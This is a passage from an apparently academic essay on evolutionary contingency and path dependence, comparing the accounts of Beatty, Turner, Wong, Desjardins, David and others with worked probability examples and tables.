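Gould's lungfish fits the reading less well. It outlives other fishes in a drought because it can cope with drought, so the sorting is biased. If every replay included the drought, the lungfish would outlive the others every time. Turner could answer that the sorting is unbiased when averaged over all the catastrophes that might have happened instead, some of which would have favoured other fishes. But that answer reintroduces the catastrophe as a source of chance, which Beatty's replay rules out.

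In *The Neo-Gouldian Argument for Evolutionary Contingency*, Wong observes that Gould never explicitly justified his claim that the sorting was unbiased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later researchers also moved many of the strangest Burgess animals out of groups of their own and onto early side branches of living groups such as the arthropods. If the animals were less varied than Gould supposed, a different set of survivors might have made less difference. Wong concludes that this does not by itself defeat the argument.

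Unbiased sorting can also produce a predictable result. Turner's example is a passive trend, in which a quantity drifts away from a limit it cannot cross. Suppose a group of mammals starts at the smallest possible size, 1, and each species is as likely to grow by one unit as to shrink by one, except that a species at size 1 stays there instead of shrinking. The expected average size rises from 1 to 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 2 after three. Nobody can say which species will grow, but the average will rise in nearly every run with enough species. Turner therefore thinks passive trends have little to do with contingency in the unpredictability sense. They do depend on the starting size, since a group starting far above the limit would show no such trend at first.

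### Does it matter where the contingency comes from?

McConwell and Currie think philosophers have attended too much to the pattern of possibilities and too little to the process behind it. They call an account of contingency source-independent if it requires only a certain pattern, such as two possible outcomes from one start. Beatty's diagrams are source-independent because the arrows from A to O could stand for any process. A source-dependent account also specifies the process that produces the pattern and which outcomes it covers, as in "Cell size in these bacteria is contingent because mutations arose in different orders." The same event can be described either way.

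They think that Gould's use of contingency needs the fuller description. Gould wanted to show that natural selection, which works within populations, cannot account for the large-scale history of life. They reconstruct his argument as having two premises: life's large-scale history is contingent, and if it is contingent, selection cannot fully explain it. They accept that philosophers have clarified what the first premise means, but they object to the second because selection can itself make outcomes contingent.

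Their example is the three-colour vision of apes and many monkeys. According to one hypothesis, it spread because it helped fruit-eaters pick out ripe fruit among leaves. If so, its spread was contingent upon the trait being heritable, because otherwise the better-sighted animals would not have had better-sighted young. It also depended on order, since three-colour vision could spread as an adaptation to fruit-eating only after the animals had begun to eat fruit. Both are cases of causal dependence that follow from the ordinary theory of selection, so neither implies that selection can't explain colour vision.

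McConwell and Currie add that selection can also produce contingency in the unpredictability sense, because evolution becomes unpredictable to anyone who leaves out facts about fitness and heritability. This part of their argument is weaker because it makes contingency depend on what the observer leaves out, a reading that Turner's term "causal insufficiency" was meant to exclude. Once the omitted facts are included, selection may be sufficient for the outcome. Their main point still holds, because an outcome's causal dependence on its past need not be a reason to look beyond selection. A follower of Gould has to show that the contingency comes from some process other than selection.

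The same point helps clarify the dispute between Beatty and Turner. Beatty names mutation as a source of contingency and Turner names unbiased species sorting, but Beatty may be talking about change within populations and Turner about the large-scale pattern. If so, they do not disagree. If both mean the large-scale pattern, their disagreement is empirical, and each has to show that his process has large effects on it. Turner told McConwell and Currie that he accepts sources of contingency at both scales.

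Beatty objected that the maltose experiment of Travisano and colleagues mixed drift with mutation in its category of "chance," and Turner objected that it left out species sorting. McConwell and Currie defend combining drift and mutation because both produce change that does not track the environment, so it is reasonable to measure them together when comparing them with selection. Turner's objection matters only if the experiment is treated as evidence about large-scale evolution, and bacteria in flasks bear on that only indirectly, if at all.

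### Contingency in human history

Social scientists use the word even more loosely than biologists do. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, counted eight uses. Some writers call an event contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, and others if it depends on something else. Still others equate contingency with chance, free will, path dependence, chaos, unpredictability or the coming together of separate causes.

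He sorts these uses by what they assume about determinism. In diachronic contingency, as he calls it, there is one world whose future branches. Sally may or may not find a treasure chest, and since both futures are open, something like real chance or free choice must settle which occurs. Synchronic contingency comes from logic and involves separate possible worlds. Sally finds the chest in one world and not in the other, and no chance is needed because neither world branches. In deterministic contingency, only one course of events is possible, but it surprises someone who could not see all the causes. For example, a hunter with good aim misses a buck because a breeze has blown a branch into the bullet's path. In principle, the histories of the branch and the breeze could be traced back without a gap, but the hunter knew nothing of either.

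The historian J. B. Bury, in an essay on Cleopatra's nose that Ballinger discusses, treated this last kind of contingency as a matter of degree. If a meteorite had killed Napoleon early in his career, Bury wrote, that would have been the purest contingency, because the meteorite's path had nothing to do with Napoleon's career. His assassination by someone who hated his policies would have been less purely contingent, since the policies that made his death matter would also have helped to cause it.

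Ballinger thinks social scientists should drop the synchronic kind of contingency, even if they talk about possible worlds. They speak of rewinding the tape, which assumes a single history that might branch, and they ask whether an alternative was plausible, whereas possible-worlds logic covers only whether it was possible. That leaves the diachronic and deterministic kinds, and choosing between them means taking a side on determinism. Someone who calls a win at roulette contingent may mean that nothing determined where the ball would land, or only that nobody could have traced the forces that determined it.

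Ballinger's diachronic kind of contingency matches the strong version of Beatty's unpredictability sense, in which even the complete state of the world does not determine the outcome. His deterministic kind resembles the weaker version, in which the state of a limited system is not enough because something outside it intervenes. He does not count chaos as contingency because the surprise in the logistic map comes from inside a closed system, whereas a branch or a meteorite comes from outside the system under study.

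Ballinger rejects the causal-dependence sense because he thinks "contingent upon" is only an obscure way of saying that one thing causes another. Beatty's marble example suggests that he dismisses it too quickly, because historians often want to know whether an event, like the marble's resting place, would have happened from almost any starting point. Ballinger's complaint about ambiguity is stronger. He quotes the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone, who saw a growing consensus that Britain's industrialisation was "contingent and conjunctural." This might mean that Britain could have failed to industrialise from the very same position, or that several separate developments, each with its own causes, happened to meet there.

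## How does Desjardins define path dependence?

Some of the social scientists in Ballinger's survey used "contingent" to mean path dependent. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains that economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the path of earlier outcomes and not only on current conditions. Eric Desjardins, a philosopher at Western University in Canada, has developed the idea for biology. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Historical Contingency & Biological Entanglement* reports that he has tried since his doctorate to explain how historical contingency makes evolution path dependent, and has worked extensively on this with Beatty.

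### Three conditions

Desjardins says that a process has historicity when its past matters to its outcome. His 2011 article, *Historicity and experimental evolution*, sets three conditions for historicity, which Ereshefsky and Turner quote. The process must have several possible past states and several possible outcomes, and the probability of a given outcome must depend on which historical conditions occurred.

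Ereshefsky and Turner match Desjardins's requirement of several possible outcomes to Beatty's unpredictability sense, and his requirement about probability to Beatty's causal-dependence sense. Beatty's combined definition requires earlier states to be necessary for an outcome, whereas Desjardins requires only that they change its probability. Desjardins's conditions therefore cover the case that Beatty's definition missed, the bowl with a ridge and a random device on the left only. In that case the starting side changes the probability of cup Y, although neither side is necessary for it.

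Desjardins's definition matches the unpredictability sense less closely. The bowl with a ridge and no random device meets all three conditions. There are two possible pasts and two possible outcomes, and the probability of X is 1 after one past and 0 after the other. Desjardins writes that having several outcomes "entails that things could have been otherwise". In this bowl, that is true only because the marble could have started somewhere else, while Beatty's unpredictability sense requires two possible outcomes from the *same* start.

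The condition about probability implies the other two. If an outcome has a probability of 0.9 after one past and 0.1 after another, there must be at least two possible pasts and at least two possible outcomes. Pure chance does not meet this condition, because with the random device and no ridge, the chance of X is one half wherever the marble started.

### A branching tree

Suppose a process starts in state A and moves to B1 or B2 with equal probability. From B1 it goes to outcome S1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to S2. From B2 it goes to S1 with probability 0.1.

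At the start, the total probability of S1 is the sum of the probabilities of the routes to it, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After the first branch, its conditional probability, meaning its probability given what has happened so far, is either 0.9 or 0.1. In a weaker version of the same process, the probability of S1 is 0.55 after B1 and 0.45 after B2.

| Probability of S1 | Strong case | Weak case |
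|---|---|---|
| At A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After B1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| After B2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

We can't tell these processes apart from the total probability alone. To see whether the first branch matters, we have to compare the probabilities after B1 and B2.

The total probability of S1 also depends on how likely each branch is. If the chance of going to B1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.26 in the strong case but only to 0.47 in the weak one.

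Both cases meet Desjardins's conditions. As Ereshefsky and Turner point out, he sets no limit on how probable an outcome may be, so an outcome can be both historically contingent and easy to predict. S1 would still be historically contingent if it had a probability of 0.99 after B1 and 0.98 after B2.

Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, names Desjardins among the philosophers who think that contingency should come in degrees. The three conditions suggest that it can vary with the number of possible pasts, the number of possible outcomes, and how much the past changes the probability of an outcome. In the strong case, the past changes that probability a great deal.

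One process can have more possible histories than another even though each history affects the outcome less. A population might have thousands of possible histories that each shift the probability of some trait by less than one per cent, while a marble has two possible starting sides that shift the probability of X from 0 to 1. Desjardins's conditions don't determine which of these is more path dependent overall.

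### The start and the route

Desjardins distinguishes two forms of historicity, dependence on initial conditions and path dependence. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates dependence on initial conditions with a man exposed to radiation at Chernobyl, whose chance of dying from it depends largely on the dose he received. In path dependence, the events between the initial conditions and the outcome also affect the probability of the outcome, and their order may too.

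The branching tree is path dependent in this sense. Every run starts from A, so the starting state cannot explain why one run has a 0.9 chance of reaching S1 and another a 0.1 chance. Ereshefsky's example is the citrate-feeding *E. coli* population, which started out the same as the other eleven. He thinks the order of its mutations mattered, as well as which ones occurred.

Ereshefsky and Turner add that a path counts as different only if at least two events change, one of which may be the initial condition. This seems too strict. Replacing B1 with B2 changes only one event and keeps the initial condition the same, yet it is a clear case of path dependence.

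Ereshefsky uses the idea to argue that species are path dependent. Some plants produce offspring with extra sets of chromosomes, called polyploids, which cannot have viable offspring with the parent species. Most polyploids fail because they keep mating with the parent species. Those that succeed have to become asexual or evolve some way of avoiding such matings, which takes time. So although philosophers often treat polyploidy as the instant creation of a new species, whether one has begun depends on what happens to the branch afterwards as well as on the branching event.

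If the route matters, laboratories may get different results from the same evolution experiment. According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, Desjardins and colleagues in Münster suspect that making every experiment as uniform as possible won't help. They conjecture that deliberately varying the background conditions would reduce the influence of contingency and produce results that hold more widely.

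### David's long run

Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard a standard example of path dependence, gave the term a mathematical definition. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) defines a path-dependent process as one involving chance whose long-run probabilities depend on what has happened to it. He contrasts this with processes that are not path dependent. Some of these always settle into the same final state. Others, which mathematicians call ergodic, keep changing at random, but the long-run probability of finding them in each state is the same however they began.

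A standard example is an urn that contains one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, drawing another red one raises the chance only to 51 in 101. The share of red balls eventually settles, possibly anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws have the most influence on where. The order of past draws doesn't affect later ones, however, because red, red, blue leaves the urn with the same contents as blue, red, red. A process can therefore depend on what happened along the way without depending on the order in which it happened.

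David objects to the link that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had drawn between path dependence and chaos, or sensitivity to initial conditions. Chaotic systems involve no chance, so their outcomes differ only because their starting points do, whereas every urn starts with the same two balls.

Desjardins also shows that a process can be path dependent even if its next step depends only on its present state, as long as there are at least two end states that it can enter and never leave. Genetic drift without mutation is an example, since one gene version or the other eventually takes over for good. The past still matters in such a process because it helped determine the present state.

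Desjardins counts a process as path dependent only if it has several possible outcomes. David also excludes processes with a single inescapable end state, which he calls "pre-destined", even if chance determines the route to that end. Wong objects that on one understanding of path dependence an outcome can still be inevitable, but he exempts Desjardins's account from this criticism.

David and Desjardins differ more in how they treat time. If a machine turns a coin over with probability one tenth each minute, the side that was up at the start is still more likely to be up after a few minutes. By Desjardins's conditions, the coin's position then depends on its past. In the long run, though, heads and tails are equally likely whatever the starting side, so by David's definition the process is path independent. Evolution has had a finite time, about 3.8 billion years, so the finite case is more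 relevant to biology.

### How much of the past survives

In his doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009), Desjardins wrote that what characterises a historical process above all is that it can preserve information about its past. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2014), Sober and Steel worked out how fast evolution loses such information.

Let *e* be the probability that the machine turns over the coin on the table in a given minute, and let *m* be the chance that the coin now shows its starting side. It will show that side a minute later if it shows it now and isn't turned over, or if it shows the other side now and is turned over, so the chance is then *m*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*e*. Each minute brings the chance closer to one half, multiplying its distance from one half by 1 − 2*e*. The chance starts at 1, so after *t* minutes it is ½[1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t*].

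With *e* = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth every minute. The table also shows a ratio that Sober and Steel use as a measure of evidence: the probability of the coin's present side if it started on that side, divided by the probability if it started on the other. The last column gives the mutual information between the start and the present, assuming the two starts were equally likely. This is how much one learns on average about one by observing the other, measured in bits. A bit is what one learns from seeing the result of a fair coin toss.

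| Minutes | Chance of matching the start | Likelihood ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 9.0 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 1.24 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 1.02 | 0.0001 |

Sober and Steel mention a convention that counts a ratio of 8 or more as strong evidence. Seeing the coin after one minute gives strong evidence of how it started, but seeing it after twenty minutes is practically useless.

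Sober and Steel prove that something similar happens in a large class of processes. In these processes, the next step depends only on the present state, and within some fixed number of steps there is always at least some minimum chance of getting from any state to any other. The information the present carries about the past then falls towards zero at least exponentially as the time between them grows.

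This result does not hold for drift without mutation, because a population in which one trait has taken over can never return to a mixture. Suppose that, after a very long time, all 100 members of a population have trait A rather than its alternative, B. Under drift, this favours the hypothesis that 95 members had A at the start over the hypothesis that only 5 did by a ratio of 95 to 5, or 19, and the ratio does not shrink as more time passes.

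With selection, the ratio is (1 − *c*^95)/(1 − *c*^5), where *c* is the fitness of B divided by that of A. If B is a tenth less fit than A, *c* is 0.9 and the ratio is only about 2.4. A would probably have taken over from 95 and had a fair chance from 5, so its success is weak evidence of how common it was at the start. If B is a tenth fitter than A, *c* is 1.1 and the ratio is about 14,000, because a trait that selection opposes almost never takes over unless it starts out common.

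This helps explain why Beatty's whale pelvis is informative. Sober and Steel quote Darwin's remark that adaptive characters are "almost valueless" for working out relationships, and cite his example of the fins of whales and fish. Any lineage that lives by swimming is likely to acquire fins, so fins reveal little about its ancestors, while a pelvis that no longer supports legs reveals much more.

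Selection sometimes preserves information about the past, though. If it favours whichever trait is already more common, A takes over when it starts in the majority and disappears when it starts in the minority. This corresponds to the bowl with a ridge. Sober and Steel find that in this case the present state provides more information about the past than it does under drift.

Lineage splitting also preserves information. A very old ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with only two, because each descendant carries separate evidence.

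Mutual information also gives path dependence a single scale, which Desjardins's conditions lack. It is greater than zero exactly when the probability of some outcome differs between pasts that could have occurred, which is what his conditions require. In the branching tree, the first branch carries 0.53 bits of information about the outcome in the strong case, like the coin after one minute, and 0.007 bits in the weak case, like the coin after about ten minutes.

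### Networks instead of trees

Desmond (2017) uses mutual information in this way in *Symmetry breaking and the emergence of path-dependence*. He thinks the two usual pictures of path dependence, landscapes and trees, both have serious limitations.

A landscape represents a process as a ball rolling among hills, where each valley is a possible outcome. Biologists draw similar landscapes in which height represents fitness, but Desmond cites critics who doubt that these work even as metaphors. He also makes a comparison with physics, where any motion that follows the slope of a single fixed landscape is path independent in one respect. For example, a hiker who climbs from a village to a summit gains the same height by every trail.

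A different problem with trees is that their branches never rejoin. The diagram from A to S1 and S2 is not strictly a tree, because both B1 and B2 can lead to S1. Redrawing it as a tree would give it four separate endpoints and hide that two of them are the same outcome.

Desmond replaces both pictures with a causal network, in which arrows with probabilities connect earlier states to later ones and routes can merge as well as divide. He calls the network symmetrical at a given moment if the outcome is equally probable from every state the process could be in. History matters when this symmetry breaks and the outcome becomes more probable from some states than from others. In the strong case, the network is trivially symmetrical at A because there is only one state. The symmetry breaks at the next step, when the probability of S1 becomes 0.9 or 0.1.

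He proves that a network that is symmetrical at one moment was symmetrical at every earlier moment. Suppose that B1 and B2 each lead to C1 or C2, and that the probability of S1 is 0.5 from either C1 or C2. Even if B1 leads to C1 with a probability of 0.9, the probability of S1 from B1 is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The choice between B1 and B2 affects the intermediate state but not the probability of S1. The proof assumes that the present state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If going through B1 left some trace that the description of C1 omitted, the result would not follow.

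Desmond concludes that mass extinctions, which Gould treated as a main source of contingency, also remove some historicity if they make it harder to reconstruct what came before. An extinction can make the future less predictable while destroying evidence of the past.

Another of his proofs concerns how finely we describe a process. Suppose four starting states each lead to a different outcome, with no chance involved. If we group the outcomes into pairs, two starts lead to each outcome, and the past seems to matter less. If we group the starts into pairs instead, each group can lead to two outcomes, and the process looks unpredictable. Leaving the pelvis out of a description of the whale groups outcomes in this way. Desmond accordingly treats path dependence as a property of an explanation or representation of a process, not of the process itself.

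His measure gives little weight to rare events, even those that would have changed the outcome. In the strong case, suppose that the process goes to B1 with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5. The branches still lead to S1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but the mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.025 because the process rarely takes the other branch. Giving rare events little weight is reasonable if the question is how much history matters on average, but Gould was interested in them too.

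### Copper in acid

Ereshefsky and Turner object that Desjardins's conditions, like Beatty's two senses, are too broad. Suppose a piece of copper dissolves because somebody put it in sulphuric acid and copper generally dissolves in that acid. Philosophers usually contrast this kind of explanation, in which a general law and a starting condition account for the result, with historical explanation. Yet the case meets Desjardins's conditions, since the copper might not have gone into the acid, it might not have dissolved, and its chance of dissolving depended on whether it went in.

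Desjardins could answer with his own distinction between dependence on initial conditions and path dependence. The copper example shows the first, and no later event has to make a difference to the outcome. He could therefore reserve the label "historical" for path dependence, but he would then have to give up his claim that the three conditions are enough for historicity. He would give up less by answering that the conditions identify when the past matters to an outcome, and that what makes an *explanation* distinctively historical is a further question.

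Ereshefsky and Turner are not entirely consistent on this point. They fault Desjardins for treating explanations from initial conditions as historical, but when they rank historical explanations by strength, they describe those same explanations as weak ones. The copper example would rank at the bottom, and an account that traced the mutations leading to citrate-feeding bacteria would rank much higher.

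## Can an outcome depend on its past and still be inevitable?

Wong thinks a contingent outcome must be evitable, meaning that it fails to occur in at least one of the histories under consideration. He argues that an outcome can depend causally on its past, or be sensitive to initial conditions, without being evitable. If a factory conveyor belt tips every piece of copper into a tank of sulphuric acid, each piece is bound to dissolve, but its dissolving still depends on the belt putting it there. Wong thinks many accounts of contingency fail to exclude cases like this.

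### Needing a cause that was bound to occur

Wong takes the central distinction from the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, who drew it for human history in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). In one of Wong's examples, wings can evolve only in animals with a certain body plan, so the body plan is causally necessary for wings. It is also causally sufficient if every lineage that has it evolves wings. Whether the body plan itself had to evolve is a separate question. If it always evolves and always leads to wings, wings are inevitable even though they depend on it.

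Gould's description of historical explanation leaves open whether an outcome that depends on its past could still be inevitable. He wrote in *Wonderful Life* that an event E arises because D came before it, preceded by C, B and A, and that without any one of these E would not exist or would be substantially different. This makes the earlier events necessary for E, but it doesn't imply that any of them might have failed to happen. Beatty gives the example that if an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, they would have lasted much longer had the extraterrestrials who sent it called it back at the last second. He finds this scenario too unrealistic to help explain what happened, and the conditional gives us no reason to think that the asteroid might have missed.

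Wong insists on evitability for several reasons. Gould expected a different outcome whether or not the replay started from an altered state, so both his versions of the replay share that expectation. And if "contingent" meant only "dependent on the past", Conway Morris could agree that human evolution was contingent and still call it inevitable, and he and Gould would not disagree.

Wong's remaining reason concerns evidence. RNA, a close relative of DNA, is built from four chemical bases. Wong cites studies suggesting that formamide, a simple compound plentiful on the early Earth, tends to produce exactly those four. The studies bear on whether life was likely to end up with these bases, but not on how different life would have been with others. If contingency were only a matter of dependence, they would be irrelevant to whether the bases were contingent.

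Wong's objection applies to causal dependence taken alone, because an outcome that satisfies Beatty's combined definition of 2006 could have failed to occur. Even alone, causal dependence distinguishes the whale's pelvis from the marble in the smooth bowl. Wong has shown that causal dependence misses part of what Gould wanted from contingency, but not that the idea is mistaken.

### Reliable routes and robust outcomes

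To explain what causal dependence leaves out, Wong describes St Pancras station in London, where trains leave for Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam. If every train to Paris has to pass through Lille, then arriving in Paris depends on having passed through Lille. The destination is also sensitive to initial conditions, because the platforms are side by side and a few steps in the wrong direction can put a passenger in another country. Yet passengers rarely end up in the wrong city, because they read the signs and listen to the announcements, and engineers maintain the trains and the track.

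Wong uses the term trajectory propensity for the probability that events follow a particular course. Counterfactual robustness is whether the outcome would still occur if earlier conditions had been different. For example, arriving in Paris by train is robust if trains could take another route should the usual line close. But if the usual line never closes, passengers reach Paris whether or not another route exists.

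Wong makes the same point by adapting an analogy of Elliott Sober's. A marble released in a bowl with two wells ends in the well on the side where it was released. A right-handed experimenter nearly always releases it on the right, so it nearly always ends in the right well. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain why a release on the left would have sent the marble to the left well, and the experimenter's right-handedness explains why such releases are rare.

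A critic might reply that the distinction depends on what the model includes. If we include the experimenter, her handedness becomes another condition that could have been different. Wong answers that the larger model will have its own starting conditions, with their own probabilities. Suppose that nine in ten people are right-handed and, to invent a figure, that people release the marble on the side of their preferred hand 99 times in 100. The chance of the right well is then 0.99 for a known right-hander and 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 for an experimenter picked at random. What the model includes changes this chance, but in both models the probability of a start is distinct from its effect.

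The marble's resting place is uncertain only if the bowl has two wells and the experimenter releases the marble inconsistently. If there is one well, the marble reaches the bottom however it is released, and if there are two, a marble released the same way every time always ends up in the same one.

Wong reads Conway Morris as claiming only robustness, because Conway Morris leaves open whether life was likely to begin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that life begins on one suitable planet in a billion and that minds like ours follow nine times out of ten. Such minds are then nearly inevitable once life begins, but any particular suitable planet has less than one chance in a billion of producing them.

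Wong also suggests that Gould had only robustness in mind, which would explain why he didn't count genetic drift as a source of contingency. This is hard to reconcile with Gould's description of survival among the Burgess animals as a lottery. When he said that *Pikaia* might easily have died out, he was talking about how probable the actual course of events was.

### Sensitive outcomes that never vary

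According to Wong, the most popular account of contingency is sensitivity to initial conditions, and it has the same gap. He imagines an extremely sensitive case, an adaptation that depends on an organism having one genome rather than another that differs by a single unit of DNA. But if cells correct copying errors so reliably that only one of the two genomes is ever common, the adaptation will evolve either nearly always or hardly ever. Similarly, the chaotic logistic map gives the same result every time if something holds the starting population fixed.

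Ben-Menahem is a leading advocate of the sensitivity account, which Wong criticizes using Ben-Menahem's own distinction. Since Ben-Menahem wanted to keep contingency separate from chance, she could reply that an outcome that depended on a tiny detail was unstable, and therefore contingent, even if the detail was very likely. The disagreement is then partly about which property to call contingency. But anyone who wants to know whether history might really have gone otherwise still has to ask how likely the detail was.

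A process that is path dependent in the economists' sense, for which Wong quotes David, can also have an inevitable outcome. Suppose a process goes from its start to B1 or B2 with equal probability. From B1 it goes to C1 nine times in ten and otherwise to C2, and from B2 the odds are reversed. Both C1 and C2 always lead to O. Whether the process reaches B1 or B2 affects its chance of reaching C1 or C2, but O occurs every time.

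This criticism of David is only partly fair, because he excludes "pre-destined" processes. Wong admits that it is unclear whether David meant to require several outcomes. Still, an outcome can be practically inevitable even when others are possible. If the urn of red and blue balls starts with 999 red and one blue, the process is still path dependent by David's definition, but the share of red has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of settling below 99 per cent.

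### Making the past uncertain

One way to rule out inevitable outcomes is to require that the earlier events were themselves uncertain. As Wong reports, Beatty came to think that causal dependence alone didn't capture the chanciness of evolution. In *When What Had to Happen Was Not Bound to Happen* (2011), he and Isabel Carrera proposed combining causal dependence with unpredictable earlier events. The title refers to an earlier event that had to happen for the outcome to occur but was not guaranteed to happen.

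The 2011 proposal puts chance in a different place from Beatty's 2006 definition, where it enters between the earlier state and the outcome. In the bowl with a ridge, the starting side guarantees cup X, so the 2006 definition excludes this case. But if a radioactive atom determines the side, X counts as contingent under the 2011 proposal. The citrate-feeding *E. coli* seem to satisfy both versions, since the earlier mutation happened by chance and did not guarantee the new ability.

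However, an antecedent can be unpredictable in the strict sense and still have a probability of 0.999. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, deal with this by distinguishing mere from radical contingency. An outcome is merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have occurred, however probable it was. For example, life on Earth depends on nucleic acids such as DNA and RNA, but the energy of asteroid impacts readily creates these, so they are probably common in the universe. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that are unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories.

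The requirement works because an outcome can't be more probable than an event it needs. But "unlikely" has to apply to the events taken together, since an outcome that needs ten successive coin tosses to land heads has a probability of about 0.001, although each toss has an even chance of landing heads. "Unlikely" also has to mean unlikely over a whole history. A mutation with one chance in a thousand of arising in a given century has a better than 99 per cent chance of arising at least once in 5,000 centuries. Powell and Mariscal recognise this problem and ask whether a single history of life contains enough opportunities to make improbable outcomes probable.

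Wong's own solution is to define contingency by the probability of the outcome, without reference to its causes. An outcome is contingent if its total objective probability, within a stated range of histories, is neither 0 nor 1. The lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. Any mixture of unlikely antecedents and later accidents can produce such a probability, and the definition applies whether Gould's tape restarts from an identical state or an altered one. Wong sets aside whether probabilities other than 0 and 1 can exist if determinism is true.

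### Adding up the routes

In Wong's worked example, an event A1 has a probability of 0.4. If A1 occurs, B1 follows with probability 0.3, and if B1 occurs, the outcome O1 follows with probability 0.6. We can multiply these numbers because each one after the first is the probability of a step given the step before it. The probability of O1 is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072 before any of the events has happened, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 when only A1 has happened, and 0.6 once B1 has happened. The probability is lower the further back we start because more uncertain steps remain.

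Later in his manuscript, Wong gives 0.0072 for what appears to be the same route, but the product is 0.072, so he seems to have misplaced the decimal point. He adds two more routes there and gets a total of 0.14. If that total is right, the two extra routes contribute about 0.068 together.

A simpler case with invented numbers shows how the adding works. Suppose A2 happens whenever A1 does not, B2 follows A2 half the time, and B2 leads to O1 with probability 0.2.

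| Route to O1 | First event | Second event | Last step | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A1 and B1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| Through A2 and B2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| Total | | | | 0.132 |

Each whole-route figure is a trajectory propensity. The route through A2 nearly doubles the total and makes O1 more robust, since O1 can occur without A1.

Wong writes that robustness depends on the number of alternative routes. But the probability of the routes matters more to O1's total probability than how many there are, because a new route can draw histories away from one more likely to lead to O1. In the single-route example, suppose half of A1's 0.4 passes to a new event, A3, after which O1 has a probability of only 0.05. O1 now has two routes instead of one, but its total probability falls from 0.072 to 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.046.

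### Total and conditional probability

Wong's definition uses the total probability of an outcome, while Desjardins's account of path dependence compares conditional probabilities. In the table's example, O1 has a probability of 0.18 after A1 and 0.10 after A2. Desjardins would call O1 path dependent because these differ. If the probability of A1 doubled to 0.8, the conditional probabilities would stay the same, but the total would rise from 0.132 to 0.164.

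The two accounts can conflict, as one of Desjardins's examples shows. A process goes to S1 with probability 0.8 or to S2 with probability 0.2, and from either one it goes to S3 or S4 with equal probability. The total probability of S3 is 0.5, so S3 is contingent by Wong's definition. But it is not path dependent, because its probability is the same after S1 as after S2.

Wong maintains that history matters in his account too, because each earlier event contributes to the outcome's total probability. In this example, the route through S1 contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the probability of S3, and the route through S2 contributes 0.1. But the contributions differ only because the process goes through S1 more often, and S3 is equally likely after either one. Wong has a better example involving two mutations, G1 and G2, in which the outcome has a probability of 0.27 if G1 comes first and 0.1 if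 G2 does. History clearly matters there, but Desjardins's comparison also shows that it does.

When a fair coin is tossed once, heads has a total probability of one half, so it is contingent by Wong's definition, although nothing in the coin's past makes heads any more or less likely. In *Sources of evolutionary contingency*, Wong measures the strength of a source of contingency by its entropy. A fair coin would score one bit, the highest possible for a process with two outcomes. Ereshefsky and Turner quote a stricter test from a manuscript by Beatty, Desjardins and Crawford, in which history matters to an outcome if a historically possible alternative to the actual past would have led to a different result. The coin toss fails this test, since no alternative past would have settled how the coin landed.

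Wong could answer that evolutionary outcomes, unlike a single toss, come at the end of long chains of uncertain events, whose probabilities enter the product. That describes evolution well, but it does not follow from his definition. He rejected causal dependence because it does not *entail* evitability, even though the antecedents of evolutionary outcomes are often chancy. By the same standard, his own definition does not entail that history matters.

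His verdicts on the rival accounts make this more awkward. He judges each account by whether it guarantees that the outcome could have failed to occur, allows degrees of contingency, and captures the importance of history.

| Account | Outcome could have failed | Varies in degree | History matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | no | no | yes |
| Sensitivity to initial conditions | no | yes | no |
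| Path dependence (Desjardins) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contingency per se (Beatty) | yes | yes | no |
| Probability between 0 and 1 (Wong) | yes | yes | yes |

Wong adds a probability between 0 and 1 to Beatty's contingency per se, but no reference to the past, so it is hard to see why Wong's account should count as historical if Beatty's does not.

Wong accepts that Desjardins's account is the more demanding of the two. Any outcome that is path dependent in Desjardins's sense is also contingent in Wong's, provided that every past in the comparison has some chance of occurring. If the total probability of an outcome were 1, its probability would be 1 after each of those pasts, and if the total were 0, it would be 0 after each, so the conditional probabilities could not differ. The coin toss shows that an outcome can be contingent in Wong's sense without being path dependent in Desjardins's.

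The case of the right-handed experimenter shows why the proviso is needed. If she never releases the marble on the left, its total probability of ending in the right well is 1, although it would have ended elsewhere if released on the left. Desjardins requires several possible past states, and his account avoids Wong's objection only if a "possible" past is one that had some chance of occurring, not merely one we can describe.

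Wong's account concerns only the outcome, while Desjardins's concerns the process that leads to it. Wong knows of no reason to prefer one focus to the other and suggests that there may be room for both. The two accounts are suited to different questions. Whether intelligence was likely to evolve on Earth depends on its total probability, averaged over all the ways it might have happened. To learn whether the survival of *Pikaia* made any difference, we have to compare the probability of intelligence with and without *Pikaia*.

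## How contingent is an outcome, and relative to what?

Calculating Wong's total probability or Desjardins's conditional probabilities requires first specifying which alternatives to include and what counts as the same outcome. For example, the survival of *Pikaia* may have mattered a great deal to whether animals with backbones evolved but hardly at all to whether animals with eyes did, since other Burgess animals already had eyes.

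### One scale from contingent to necessary

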